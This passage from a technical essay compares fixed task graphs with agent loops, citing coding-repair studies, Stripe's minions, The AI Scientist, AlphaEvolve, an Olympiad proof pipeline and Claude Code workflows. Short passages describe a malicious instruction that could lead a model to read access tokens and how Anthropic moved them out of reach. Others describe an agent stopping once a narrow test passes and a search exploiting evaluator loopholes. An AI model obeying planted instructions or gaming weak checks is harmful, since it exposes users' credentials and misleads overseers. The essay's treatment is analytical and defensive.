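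The stage training made that adaptation far easier. The stage-trained model needed about 8 million tokens of recorded runs to match the best single-attempt score of the Qwen model without stage training, which had needed about 400 million. It also kept solving more issues when allowed over 70 turns, while the other model gained little after about 50. Yang and colleagues conclude that pipelines and loops are complementary stages in building a coding agent. On this view, the hand-built structure is still useful, but as a training curriculum instead of a run-time graph. The evidence is slightly confounded because more than half of the 150 billion tokens in the first phase of training were synthetic data that included agent-style interactions. The model had therefore practiced more than pipeline stages before it was adapted to the loop.

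### Adding structure to a loop

Two studies from mid-2026 put fixed stages back around current models, but unlike in Agentless, the model still works in a loop inside the stages.

*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes icat-agent, a system built with LangGraph. A router first checks whether the issue names the faulty file, names the faulty function, describes a fix, and explains how to reproduce the bug. If any of these is missing, an agent called the Explorer searches the code and writes a summary. A Patch Editor and a Validator then work in parallel. The Validator writes tests and reports whether each patch passes, but the Patch Editor never sees the test code, and the Validator never sees the Patch Editor's reasoning. This separation is meant to keep the Patch Editor from writing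 a patch to satisfy a weak test, and the Validator from writing a test to suit a wrong patch.

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) began with an experiment in which specialized test generators failed to improve an agent loop. On its own, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 solved 74 of 100 issues from Verified. When each of three generators in turn replaced the agent's own attempt to reproduce the bug, it solved 71, 71 and 73. One issue concerned Chinese characters that Django, a web framework, displayed as codes both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test covered only the form, so the agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and stopped without fixing the read-only page.

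Guo and colleagues responded with a three-stage pipeline. The first stage lists every behavior the issue requires and writes a test for each. The second runs those tests in a debugger, where an agent records how the failure arises, and the program rejects any diagnosis not based on runtime observations. The third gives the requirements and diagnoses to an unmodified mini-SWE-agent. This agent can disregard the suggested locations and is instructed to check for missing behaviors before it submits.

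The table shows the percentage of issues solved and the average cost per issue. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of 731 problems in several languages. SWE-Doctor's figures are averages over five models and cover only bug fixes, including 107 from Pro's Python projects.

| System and test set | Model | Loop alone | With added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| icat-agent, Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% at $0.07 | 79.4% at $0.08 |
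| icat-agent, Verified | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% at $0.05 | 64.6% at $0.07 |
| icat-agent, Pro | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 67.4% at $1.49 |
| icat-agent, Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 62.2% at $1.27 |
| SWE-Doctor, Verified | Average of five | 73.7% at $0.23 | 75.7% at $0.43 |
| SWE-Doctor, Pro | Average of five | 50.5% at $0.52 | 59.4% at $0.64 |

The gains are larger on harder problems. SWE-Doctor's extra cost works out to about $10 per additional issue solved on Verified and about $1.35 on Pro. The gains also vary by model. On Pro, SWE-Doctor added 10.3 points for GPT-5.4 but only 1.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference of one issue out of 107.

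The 18.5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the least certain, because Chen and colleagues appear to have taken the plain loops' Pro results from the public leaderboard, and differences in setup may account for part of it. For GPT-5.4 they also tested a second kind of structure, in which a central agent built with Claude Code's toolkit delegates to specialists for exploring, patching and checking. It solved 61.1% of issues at $2.67 per issue, a lower success rate and a higher cost than icat-agent's. The choice of stages and the information passed between them evidently matter more than having stages at all.

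Added structure can also make an agent miss issues that a plain loop solves. With MiniMax M2.5, icat-agent solved 37 issues that the plain loop missed but missed 19 that the plain loop solved. One recurring fault was overcomplicated patches for simple bugs in a single file. SWE-Doctor's main comparison didn't give the plain loop the extra money for a second attempt, which might have narrowed the gap on Verified.

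On Verified, newer models soon outscored both systems. The best structured result in these studies is 79.4%, and by September 2026 ten models had scored at least 92% in the plain loop. There are no comparable figures to show whether the gains on Pro will last.

### Do better models make structure obsolete?

Many developers draw a general lesson from this history. Martin (2025), an engineer who built a research agent called open deep research, bases it on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Applied to task graphs, the argument has three premises:

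1. A developer adds a fixed step because the model can't yet do something reliably.
2. Models improve, so sooner or later it can.
3. From then on, the step adds cost and may prevent the model from using a better approach.

Developers should therefore expect to remove structure, and should build it so that it can be removed. Martin draws this practical advice from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who recommends adding the structure that current models need and removing it later.

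Martin's own system, which did much the same job as the insect report, is a good illustration. The first version, from late 2024, was a workflow. One model call divided the question into sections, and parallel workers each researched and wrote one. They didn't use tool calls, because models were still unreliable at making them. Models improved at this within months, but the workflow couldn't take advantage of it. It also divided every question into sections, even when that didn't suit the question, and the finished sections often didn't fit together.

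Martin then switched to several agents that could plan their own research, but each still wrote its own section, and the reports remained disjointed. The problem went away only when he moved all the writing to one final step. He had overlooked the assumption about sections when he removed the one about tools. The writing step is still fixed in the last version, and Martin still uses LangGraph for features such as checkpoints.

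Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it approached what it judged to be its context limit. They responded by periodically clearing the context and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the leftover resets "dead weight".

Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described the second removal in March 2026, from a harness for building whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application and could fail a sprint. With Opus 4.5, the harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but when both built a tool for making video games, only the harness's tool produced playable games. After Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints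 and let the generator work continuously. He had first tried cutting many parts at once, but the result failed to match the original and he couldn't tell which missing part was responsible, so he switched to removing one component at a time.

He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the run. The evaluator had become unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found real problems in work at the edge of the model's ability.

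Smaller examples involve prompts and tools. Raykar (2025) notes that the instructions in Codex's command-line program shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 with GPT-5 Codex, and that Claude Code dropped its tool for making several edits at once. In a test of web research, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter its search results instead of having the harness pass everything into its context, and accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This directly supports the third premise, because the old arrangement was holding the model back.

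These cases show that structure can become outdated within months, but they are weaker evidence that it usually does, because developers write more often about the parts they managed to remove than about the parts they had to restore. The sources also overlap. Martin later wrote one of the Anthropic posts and co-wrote another, and all of Anthropic's accounts use the context resets as an example. The judgments about what still helped in the application harness are mostly one engineer's and are based on a small number of builds.

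The argument's weakest point is its first premise, because developers add structure for other reasons too. A bank needs a record of who approved a loan, however good the model is. Anthropic's harness guidance recommends keeping dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the program can ask the user for confirmation, and for actions that somebody may need to log and replay. Some limits matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic's hosted service used to run Claude's code in the same container as the passwords and access tokens, where a malicious instruction might persuade the model to read them. Giving the tokens narrower permissions would have relied on the model not finding a harmful use for them, an assumption that becomes less safe with each release. Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of the model's reach.

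These safeguards support task graphs less than their defenders might hope, because all of them can also be placed around an agent loop. They justify gates at certain actions, but not deciding in advance that a system must search before it reads.

Another reply is that the useful structure changes instead of disappearing. Rajasekaran writes, in a post quoted by Bob (2026) in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, that the space of interesting combinations "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves." The 2026 repair studies fit this fairly well. Agentless showed the model only the code around the places it had picked out, whereas SWE-Doctor suggests places to edit and lets the model look elsewhere. Agentless also wrote tests for the reported bug, and both new systems still do, though SWE-Doctor uses them to diagnose the bug instead of to choose among patches.

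Software may also be a poor guide to other fields because its feedback is so good. Agent loops in software benefit from tests, which expose mistakes during a run and supply the rewards used to train the next model. Research reports have no such tests, so Martin's system is a closer precedent for them, but the evidence for it is thin. The final version scored 43.5 on a research benchmark, which put it in the top ten, but he gives no scores for the two versions it replaced.

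## Agent loops inside a fixed outer graph: research, mathematics and company code

Both 2026 repair systems, icat-agent and SWE-Doctor, fix the order of the stages but let a model work in a loop inside them. This nested design is a compromise between a full task graph and a plain agent loop. The developer writes an outer graph of stages, limits and gates, and some of the nodes are agent loops.

In the insect graph, the developer could replace `search` and `extract` with one node, `investigate`, and leave the research inside it to a model:

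```
investigate    (agent loop, one copy per topic)
    tools      search, open a document, run a calculation
    limit      30 turns
    returns    claims: each with a source, a quotation
                       and the counting method
               doubts: anything that undermines the question

gate           (ordinary code)
    no claims, or a quotation isn't in its source:
        first time    -> investigate, with the reasons
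        second time   -> drop the bad claims and record the gap
    doubts isn't empty -> ask a person whether to change the question
    otherwise          -> write
```

| | Outer graph, set by the developer | Inner loop, run by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Which stage follows which | Which search, document or calculation comes next |
| Stopping | At most 30 turns and two attempts | As soon as the model considers the topic covered |
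| Result | Which fields it has and which checks it must pass | What goes into the fields |

When the model stops requesting tools, the stage ends but the run continues. If the model stops after two searches and returns nothing, the gate sends it back with a reason. The loop's transcript stays inside the node, so `write` gets the claims without the failed searches and abandoned ideas.

Shorter transcripts also reduce token use. The 50-turn loop in the earlier example used 1,325,000 input tokens. Five ten-turn loops, each starting with 2,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,500-token handoff, would use 5 × (35,000 + 45,000) = 400,000.

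The gate can test every claim that the loop returns, but it has no list of what the loop should have found. A loop that never opens the trap network's manual will still return accurate quotations about a 60% fall. If the model opens the manual, it can immediately look for paired counts, a step for which the original graph had no edge. But the model can't change the question by itself. Without the `doubts` field, what it learned about the traps would reach `write` as one more claim in a report on why insects declined.

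### Stripe's minions

Stripe, a payments company, runs unattended coding agents called minions. An engineer typically starts one with a message in the workplace chat program Slack and gets back a pull request, a proposed code change for a colleague to review. In February 2026, Stripe's *Minions* reported that more than a thousand merged pull requests a week contained no human-written code. The second part reported more than 1,300 a week.

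Stripe calls the outer graph a blueprint. A standard run goes like this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Fetch material from likely links in the request | Ordinary code |
| Write the change ("Implement task") | Agent loop |
| Run linters, which check code for style and common mistakes, and repeat as needed | Ordinary code |
| Push the change to the shared test system | Ordinary code |
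| Run the relevant tests and apply any ready-made fixes | Ordinary code |
| Repair the remaining failures ("Fix CI failures") | Agent loop, once |
| Push and test a second time | Ordinary code |
| Review the change, or take over if tests still fail | A person |

The tests come from a collection of more than three million, so a full round is slow and costs money. Stripe allows two rounds at most because it expects diminishing returns from letting a model keep retrying. The company doesn't publish how often the second round succeeds, so outsiders can't tell whether two is the right limit.

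The blueprint avoids the coverage problem because it describes only how a code change gets from a request to a reviewer and leaves the coding task to the agent loop. For more specialized work, such as a tricky migration across the whole codebase, teams write their own blueprints.

The fixed nodes guarantee that certain steps happen. A minion always runs the linters, for example, because no model decides whether to run them. Stripe also reports that coding small decisions in advance saves tokens and gives the model fewer chances to go wrong, and that "putting LLMs into contained boxes" makes the whole system more reliable. These claims are based on its engineers' experience, and the posts contain no comparison with a plain loop that has the same tools. The count of merged changes also leaves out the runs that engineers abandoned or finished by hand.

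Much of the safety comes from the machine the minion works on, which has no access to real customer data, live services or the open internet. A plain loop would be just as safe there. Blueprints did last beyond their first few months. The engineer who wrote the posts was still presenting them in May, in the talk *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026).

### The AI Scientist

Stripe's gates are good because its engineers spent years building tests. Research has few ready-made tests, but The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, is a well-known attempt to automate research anyway. The system starts with an idea in machine learning, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second version changed the first.

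| | First version, 2024 | Second version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Code that a person wrote as a template for each topic | A broad topic in words |
| Ideas | Mostly changes to the existing code | Open-ended proposals, with literature searches along the way |
| Experiments | In a line, each building on the last | A branching tree, with several running at once |
| Figures | No model looked at them | A model that reads images criticizes them |
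| Writing | Step-by-step edits | One full draft, then a separate revision |

The template limited what the first version could study, and someone had to write a new one for each topic. Yamada and colleagues also found the first version's experiments short-sighted, because each change built on the previous one.

The second version dropped the template but divided the experiments into four stages. The first stage ends when a basic prototype runs. The second tunes the settings until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets. The third carries out the main research plan, and the fourth removes parts of the method to measure what each one contributes. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. After each stage, a model picks the best experiment to start the next stage from, and the program repeats that experiment several times to measure how much the results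 vary.

Within a stage, a model writes a plan and the code for one experiment, and the program runs it. If the code crashes, or if the image-reading model finds a fault in the figures, the program labels the experiment buggy. With a fixed probability, the program next picks a buggy experiment for a model to debug. Otherwise, a model picks the most promising working experiment to improve. Fixed code and a model therefore share control over what to work on next, even within a stage.

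The first version's template fixed part of the content of the research, while the second version's stages fix only its order, so the two differ in the kind of structure they impose as well as the amount. Yamada and colleagues contrast the second version's "looser structure" with agents that follow fine-grained workflow graphs.

To test the system, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. The other two did not score high enough. Workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of papers, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conferences.

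The system proposed about forty ideas, and the researchers chose three. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They did not edit the chosen papers, and they say they wanted to see whether the system could succeed at least once, not how often it would. Because people made the final selection, the success rate of an unattended run is unknown.

The automatic gates also missed errors in the accepted paper. When the researchers inspected its code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which can make a model look better than it is. Such an overlap doesn't crash a program or make a figure look wrong. A model had checked the figures, but one caption still gave a wrong interpretation of its graph.

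It is unclear what the four stages contributed. The researchers compare the two versions feature by feature, but the first version never went through peer review, three papers are far too few to isolate the effect of one part, and the models also improved between the versions.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, handles open-ended problems by turning them into a search for a better program. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each of which represents a possible solution, and repeats a fixed cycle:

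```
repeat:
    parents = some of the better programs in the population
    child   = model("change these programs to do better")
    score   = evaluate(child)           # usually written by the user
    add child and score to the population
```

One of its problems is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks the arrangement and adds up the radii, so nobody has to know in advance what a good arrangement looks like.

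In this simple form, the model has less control over the next step than in any other system in this section. The node is a model call, not an agent loop. The model writes the changes, but code selects its input, tests the result and controls when to start again. The search is open-ended because a program can contain almost any idea, and because a bad child program does no harm. A plain loop carries its mistakes along in its context, whereas AlphaEvolve gives the bad child a low score and tends to pick other parents.

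Open-source systems with the same design help separate the effects of its parts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested variants of such a system with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. In packing 26 circles, a naive baseline eventually matched the full evolutionary method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's published result, by less than 0.1%.

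*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a research step to the cycle, so that new ideas could come from more than what the model already knew. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the starting program scored 0.791, and the search reached 0.797 without the research step and 0.815 with it. On a circle-packing task, the search scored 2.735 without the step and 2.981 with it. The basic cycle gives the model no way to get outside information, so a developer had to decide that the search needed it.

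*CVEvolve* (2026), which searches for algorithms to process scientific data, comes closest to testing the nested design directly. It keeps the rounds but puts an agent loop inside each one, so the model can inspect the data, write evaluation code, try several designs and look at plots before the round ends. The researchers compared it with OpenEvolve (an open version of AlphaEvolve) and ERA, which both follow fixed steps in every round.

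| | Rounds for comparison systems | Error during development | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEvolve, loop inside each round | | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| OpenEvolve, fixed steps | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ERA, fixed steps | 300 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

OpenEvolve and ERA had stopped improving by the end, so more rounds probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But the systems differ in many ways, and the researchers call the freer workflow only one likely contributor. Isolating its effect would require an experiment that changes only what happens inside each round.

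The evaluator is indispensable, and it takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. A search exploits whatever the score leaves out. For example, if the circle evaluator tolerated tiny overlaps to allow for rounding, the population might soon fill up with circles that overlap by exactly that much. The experts therefore had to look at the results and correct the setup, which made them a third level of control above the fixed cycle.

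This makes AlphaEvolve a poor template for the insect report. A program can add up radii, but it can't measure how well a report explains a decline in insects. The developer could have a model grade the drafts, but a few hundred rounds of grading would select drafts that get high grades, whether or not they explain the decline well. The extra rounds would also add no evidence, and on Finance-Agent no arrangement of steps made up for poor evidence.

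### A pipeline for the Mathematical Olympiad

A mathematical proof is somewhere between these two cases. It's much easier to check than a research report, but if it is in ordinary language, no simple program can give it a score. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a language model as the checker for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students. Their pipeline has these steps:

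1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigor ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, goes through the proof line by line and lists its faults. The list separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and deletes objections that are mistaken.
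5. The model corrects the proof, and the run returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the grader five times, and rejects one that keeps having serious faults.

All of these are model calls without tools, so this is also a hand-built graph with a cycle rather than a graph of agent loops. The developer fixed how to check a proof but left the model to work out how to find one.

Requiring five passes makes the gate strict. Suppose the grader overlooks a fatal error 20% of the time and wrongly faults a sound proof 10% of the time, independently on each check. A flawed proof then gets through with probability $0.2^5 \approx 0.0003$, but a sound one with probability only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Wrongly rejecting a sound proof mostly wastes time, since the proof goes back for revision. The 0.0003 figure assumes that the grader's errors are independent, which is doubtful when one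 model both writes and grades. Huang and Yang observed that the grader seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often.

They tried the pipeline on the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad with three models. For comparison, they cite tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions. In those tests, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked its best one for human graders.

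| Model | Best of 32 attempts | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

The gap is so large that the pipeline almost certainly helped, but the columns aren't strictly comparable. The 31.6% baseline doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of six, so it must include partial marks or be an average over several runs. Huang and Yang also give five out of six as 85.7%, when it is 83.3%. They ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution, so the pipeline may have used much more computing power than the 32 attempts.

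Their first successful runs on two of the problems included a hint from the researchers to try induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. They later solved both without hints and without changing the code, though at a higher cost. None of the models solved the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt falsely assumed that every tile had to lie entirely on one side of a boundary, and the rest of its proof depended on that assumption.

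A second test provides better evidence because outsiders ran it. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students that took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. This is clearer evidence that fixed structure helped than there is for Stripe's minions, The AI Scientist or AlphaEvolve, because only the program around the model changed, not the model or the problems.

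Huang and Yang don't report results with individual steps removed, so their success could be due to the grading, the corrections or simply the additional reasoning. They suggest that the additional reasoning matters a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, which they say is too few for a typical Olympiad problem, and it almost always used them all in step 1. Step 2 gives it another budget of the same size. To that extent, the graph made up for a limit of the model, and a model that could reason for longer would need it less.

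### Hundreds of open problems, mostly from one prompt

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results include full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

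OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Even 1 million tokens is about 30 times the most Gemini 2.5 Pro could use in one call in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

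This is strong evidence that hard, open-ended problems don't need a developer to lay out the stages. A year earlier, models failed most high-school problems until a pipeline of up to six steps let them solve five out of six. A stronger model has now solved research problems without anyone having to tell it when to draft, check or revise.

A single prompt means that nobody steered the work partway through, but the program could still have supplied structure by running the agent inside a harness that made it draft, check and revise. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether the model wrote each proof in one go or through repeated attempts. His complaint that the failure rate was unknown is weaker, since 372 out of about 4,000 gives a fair idea of it. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only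 ten of the results, and these summaries are too few and too compressed to reveal the control flow behind the rest.

The model did work inside some fixed structure. A person or program collected the 4,000 problems, and some check separated the 372 successes from the failures, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe that check. For 42% of the results, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean is a far better gate than Huang and Yang's grader because it doesn't miss the same errors the model does. With a gate that good, a developer can let the model work without a prescribed method and discard whatever fails, so even a 6% success rate is useful.

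Other results from 2026 relied on different amounts of human help. For First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had kept unpublished, OpenAI ran a model with limited human supervision, though its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes this as a "chaotic sprint" and reports that the company afterwards came to believe a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such challenges. In a later set of ten results, an early version of the model Astra found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalized them. According to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens for finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

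The largest effort was in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a formal proof in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the system used 10,000 agents over 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to a *Scientific American* article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That many agents need some way to divide the work and combine the results, whether people designed it or the agents worked it out.

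One of the most important results in the October release, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. A single prompt was evidently enough for hundreds of open problems, but OpenAI used a different method for this one and for Navier–Stokes.

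## Task graphs written by the model

A job with thousands of agents needs some way to divide the work. The model, rather than a developer, can write the task graph, and ordinary code can then run it.

A model can write a task graph in three ways. In the simplest, the model reads a request and writes a complete graph, which code then follows to the end. *OOPMAS* (2026), for example, builds a new set of agents and a new workflow for every query. In the second, a model receives results during the run and can replace the rest of the graph. Wei's recovery design, which uses replanning only as a last resort, works like this. The more often the model replans, the closer the system comes to an agent loop. In the third, a program tests many candidate graphs before deployment, on examples with known answers, and keeps the best one. Every later request follows that graph, so at run time it works just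 like a hand-built one.

### Claude Code's dynamic workflows

Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code, its coding agent, in May 2026. The user describes a task and Claude writes a script for it in JavaScript, which a separate program, the runtime, executes in the background. The script calls a function, `agent()`, to start a subagent, which is an agent loop with its own context and a prompt supplied by the script. Other functions run a group of subagents at once or one for each item in a list. The script can also require a subagent's answer to have certain fields, and the call fails if five attempts don't produce them.

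For the insect report, Claude might write a script along these lines:

```
angles = agent("List 4 to 6 lines of inquiry for this question")
repeat at most 3 times:
    notes  = for each angle, in parallel: agent("Research " + angle)
    claims = claims + the claims in notes
    angles = agent("List leads in these notes that nobody has followed")
    stop if angles is empty
checked = for each claim, in parallel: agent("Try to refute " + claim)
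return agent("Write a cited report on the question from " + checked)
```

If a subagent reads the field manual in the first round and finds the change of traps, another subagent can follow that lead in the second round by looking for paired counts. The work therefore adapts to the findings, although nothing rewrites the script during the run. The script has no branch for changing the question, however, so the question in its last line is still why the insects declined. Claude could fix that after the run by reading the report and writing a second script with a revised plan. Anthropic's documentation describes such sequences, in which one workflow studies some code, the next changes it and a third checks the change.

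When Claude manages subagents without a script, every result goes into Claude's context. In a workflow, the results stay in the script's variables and Claude receives only the final answer. If forty subagents return 1,500 tokens each, the workflow keeps 60,000 tokens out of the main conversation. The subagent that writes the report still relies on what the script passes to it, so a poor handoff can lose details, as in a hand-built graph.

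Before running a workflow, Claude Code can show the user a prompt that lists the planned phases. The user can start the run, read or edit the script, or cancel. If Claude has just written the script, the prompt has no option to turn off future prompts. Whether the prompt appears depends on the user's permission settings. It never appears when another program runs Claude Code without a person present, and permission rules or an automatic check then determine whether the workflow may start.

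A user who likes the result can save the script as a command and run it again with new input, such as another research question. The script is then a fixed graph, although a model wrote it. Claude Code also includes a workflow for cited research reports, `/deep-research`, which searches from several angles, cross-checks the claims and writes up those that pass. Anthropic therefore supplies a prewritten graph for the task in the running example.

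These scripts could hide missing work. If a subagent in a parallel group fails permanently, the script gets an empty value in place of its result and continues. Anthropic's example script then filters out the empty values. In a security review of 50 files, three failed subagents would leave a report on 47 files, and the user might not find out unless the script also counts the results. Workflows are supposed to prevent a model from stopping early, such as after 35 of 50 items, but a careless script can cause a milder form of the same problem.

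### What runs again after a failure

The runtime saves each subagent's result so that an interrupted run can continue. When the user relaunches the script, the runtime goes through the subagents in the order they start. It reuses saved results until it reaches a subagent that failed or now has a different prompt, then runs that one and every later one again. If the script starts A, B, C and D and B failed, the runtime reuses A's result and runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. If the user changes the order to A, C, B and D, the runtime reuses only A's result because C is now in B's place. Stopping the whole run doesn't count as a failure. A subagent that was still working starts over, but the runtime still reuses results from later subagents as long as their prompts haven't changed.

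This is why scripts can't read the clock or generate random numbers. A script that put the current time into its first prompt would produce a different prompt on every launch, so the runtime could reuse nothing. A user who needs a date can pass it in as input. The ban makes the script repeatable, but subagents may still answer the same prompt differently.

The rule is simple but can be wasteful. If subagent $k$ out of $n$ fails and all the others finish, the runtime reruns $n-k+1$ of them. With 50 subagents and a failure equally likely at any position, it reruns 25.5 on average, although only one failed. The policy-memo graph that Rosen and Rosen tested reruns only the steps that depend on a change. A similar rule here would have kept C and D if neither used B's result, but it would need a reliable list of dependencies. That list is hard to get when subagents edit the same files, because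 they can then affect each other without passing anything through the script.

Rerunning finished work can also repeat its side effects, such as an email that C already sent. The precautions for retrying payments therefore apply here even to steps that succeeded.

### Does a custom graph beat a general one?

Anthropic argues that a static, hand-written workflow usually ends up generic because it has to work for every edge case, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 is "intelligent enough" to write one for the case at hand. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's post gives no measurements to support it.

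It also leaves out the new risk that the model will plan badly. Suppose a good custom graph succeeds as often as a hand-built graph does on requests that fit it, and a bad custom graph succeeds as rarely as a hand-built graph does on requests that don't. Custom graphs then do better overall only if the model writes a good one more often than requests fit the hand-built graph. If the hand-built graph fits 70% of requests, the model has to write a good graph more than 70% of the time. In the patient-advocacy tests, models carried out a verified plan much more reliably than they found one themselves, so it isn't safe to assume they would plan that well.

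Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the same tools in three designs and averaged the results over 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax rules and trip planning. In the third design, the model wrote a separate Python program for each problem before seeing any tool results.

| Design | Average score | Cost per 100 problems |
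|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| ReAct loop | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Program written for each problem | 0.49 | $0.90 |

The custom programs beat the hand-built workflow on three tasks, tied on one and lost on fifteen. They did especially badly on retail customer service, scoring 0.15 to the loop's 0.56. This is unsurprising, because customers reveal things during the conversation that no plan written beforehand can account for.

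These results count against custom graphs, but only for this model and this kind of task. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, and Anthropic's claim is about a much stronger model. The researchers also spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems, including the hand-built workflows. All the problems in a benchmark task have much the same form, so a single graph can cover nearly all of them, while Anthropic's argument is about work that a single graph can't cover.

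The same limitation applies to *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a graph written for each question with one good graph for the whole test. On four tests of reading, programming and math, the custom graphs averaged 93.1% and the single graph 92.3%. The paper also reports that on three of the four tests, more questions were answered correctly by at least one of five reusable graphs than by the custom graphs. That comparison favors the reusable graphs, because it assumes someone can always tell which of the five answers is right.

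Two studies include dynamic workflows themselves. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 112 long programming tasks whose parts build on one another. Dynamic workflows completed 24.11% of the tasks. A mode of OpenAI's Codex that keeps working toward a stated goal completed 20.59%, the similar mode in Claude Code 17.65%, and a script that repeatedly restarts an agent on the remaining work 7.84%. The models differed, and the percentages suggest that the number of tasks did too, since 24.11% is 27 out of 112 while the other three figures fit a total of 102. The lead over Codex is small enough to be chance. In another part of the study, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 25.00% in Claude Code's ordinary loop, with an outer program that kept sending it back to unfinished parts.

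The other result is more impressive but harder to interpret. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a dynamic workflow running on GPT-4.1 answered 110 of 165 GAIA questions correctly, while the best of the study's other systems answered 77. The researchers treat this as an observation rather than a controlled comparison, because the workflow used different software and ran under different limits. None of these studies compares a dynamic workflow with a carefully hand-built graph on the same model and tasks, so Anthropic's claim remains untested.

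### The rewrite of Bun

The best-known use of dynamic workflows is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript applications, including Claude Code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move about 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the rewrite took eleven days from first commit to merge, produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of the existing tests.

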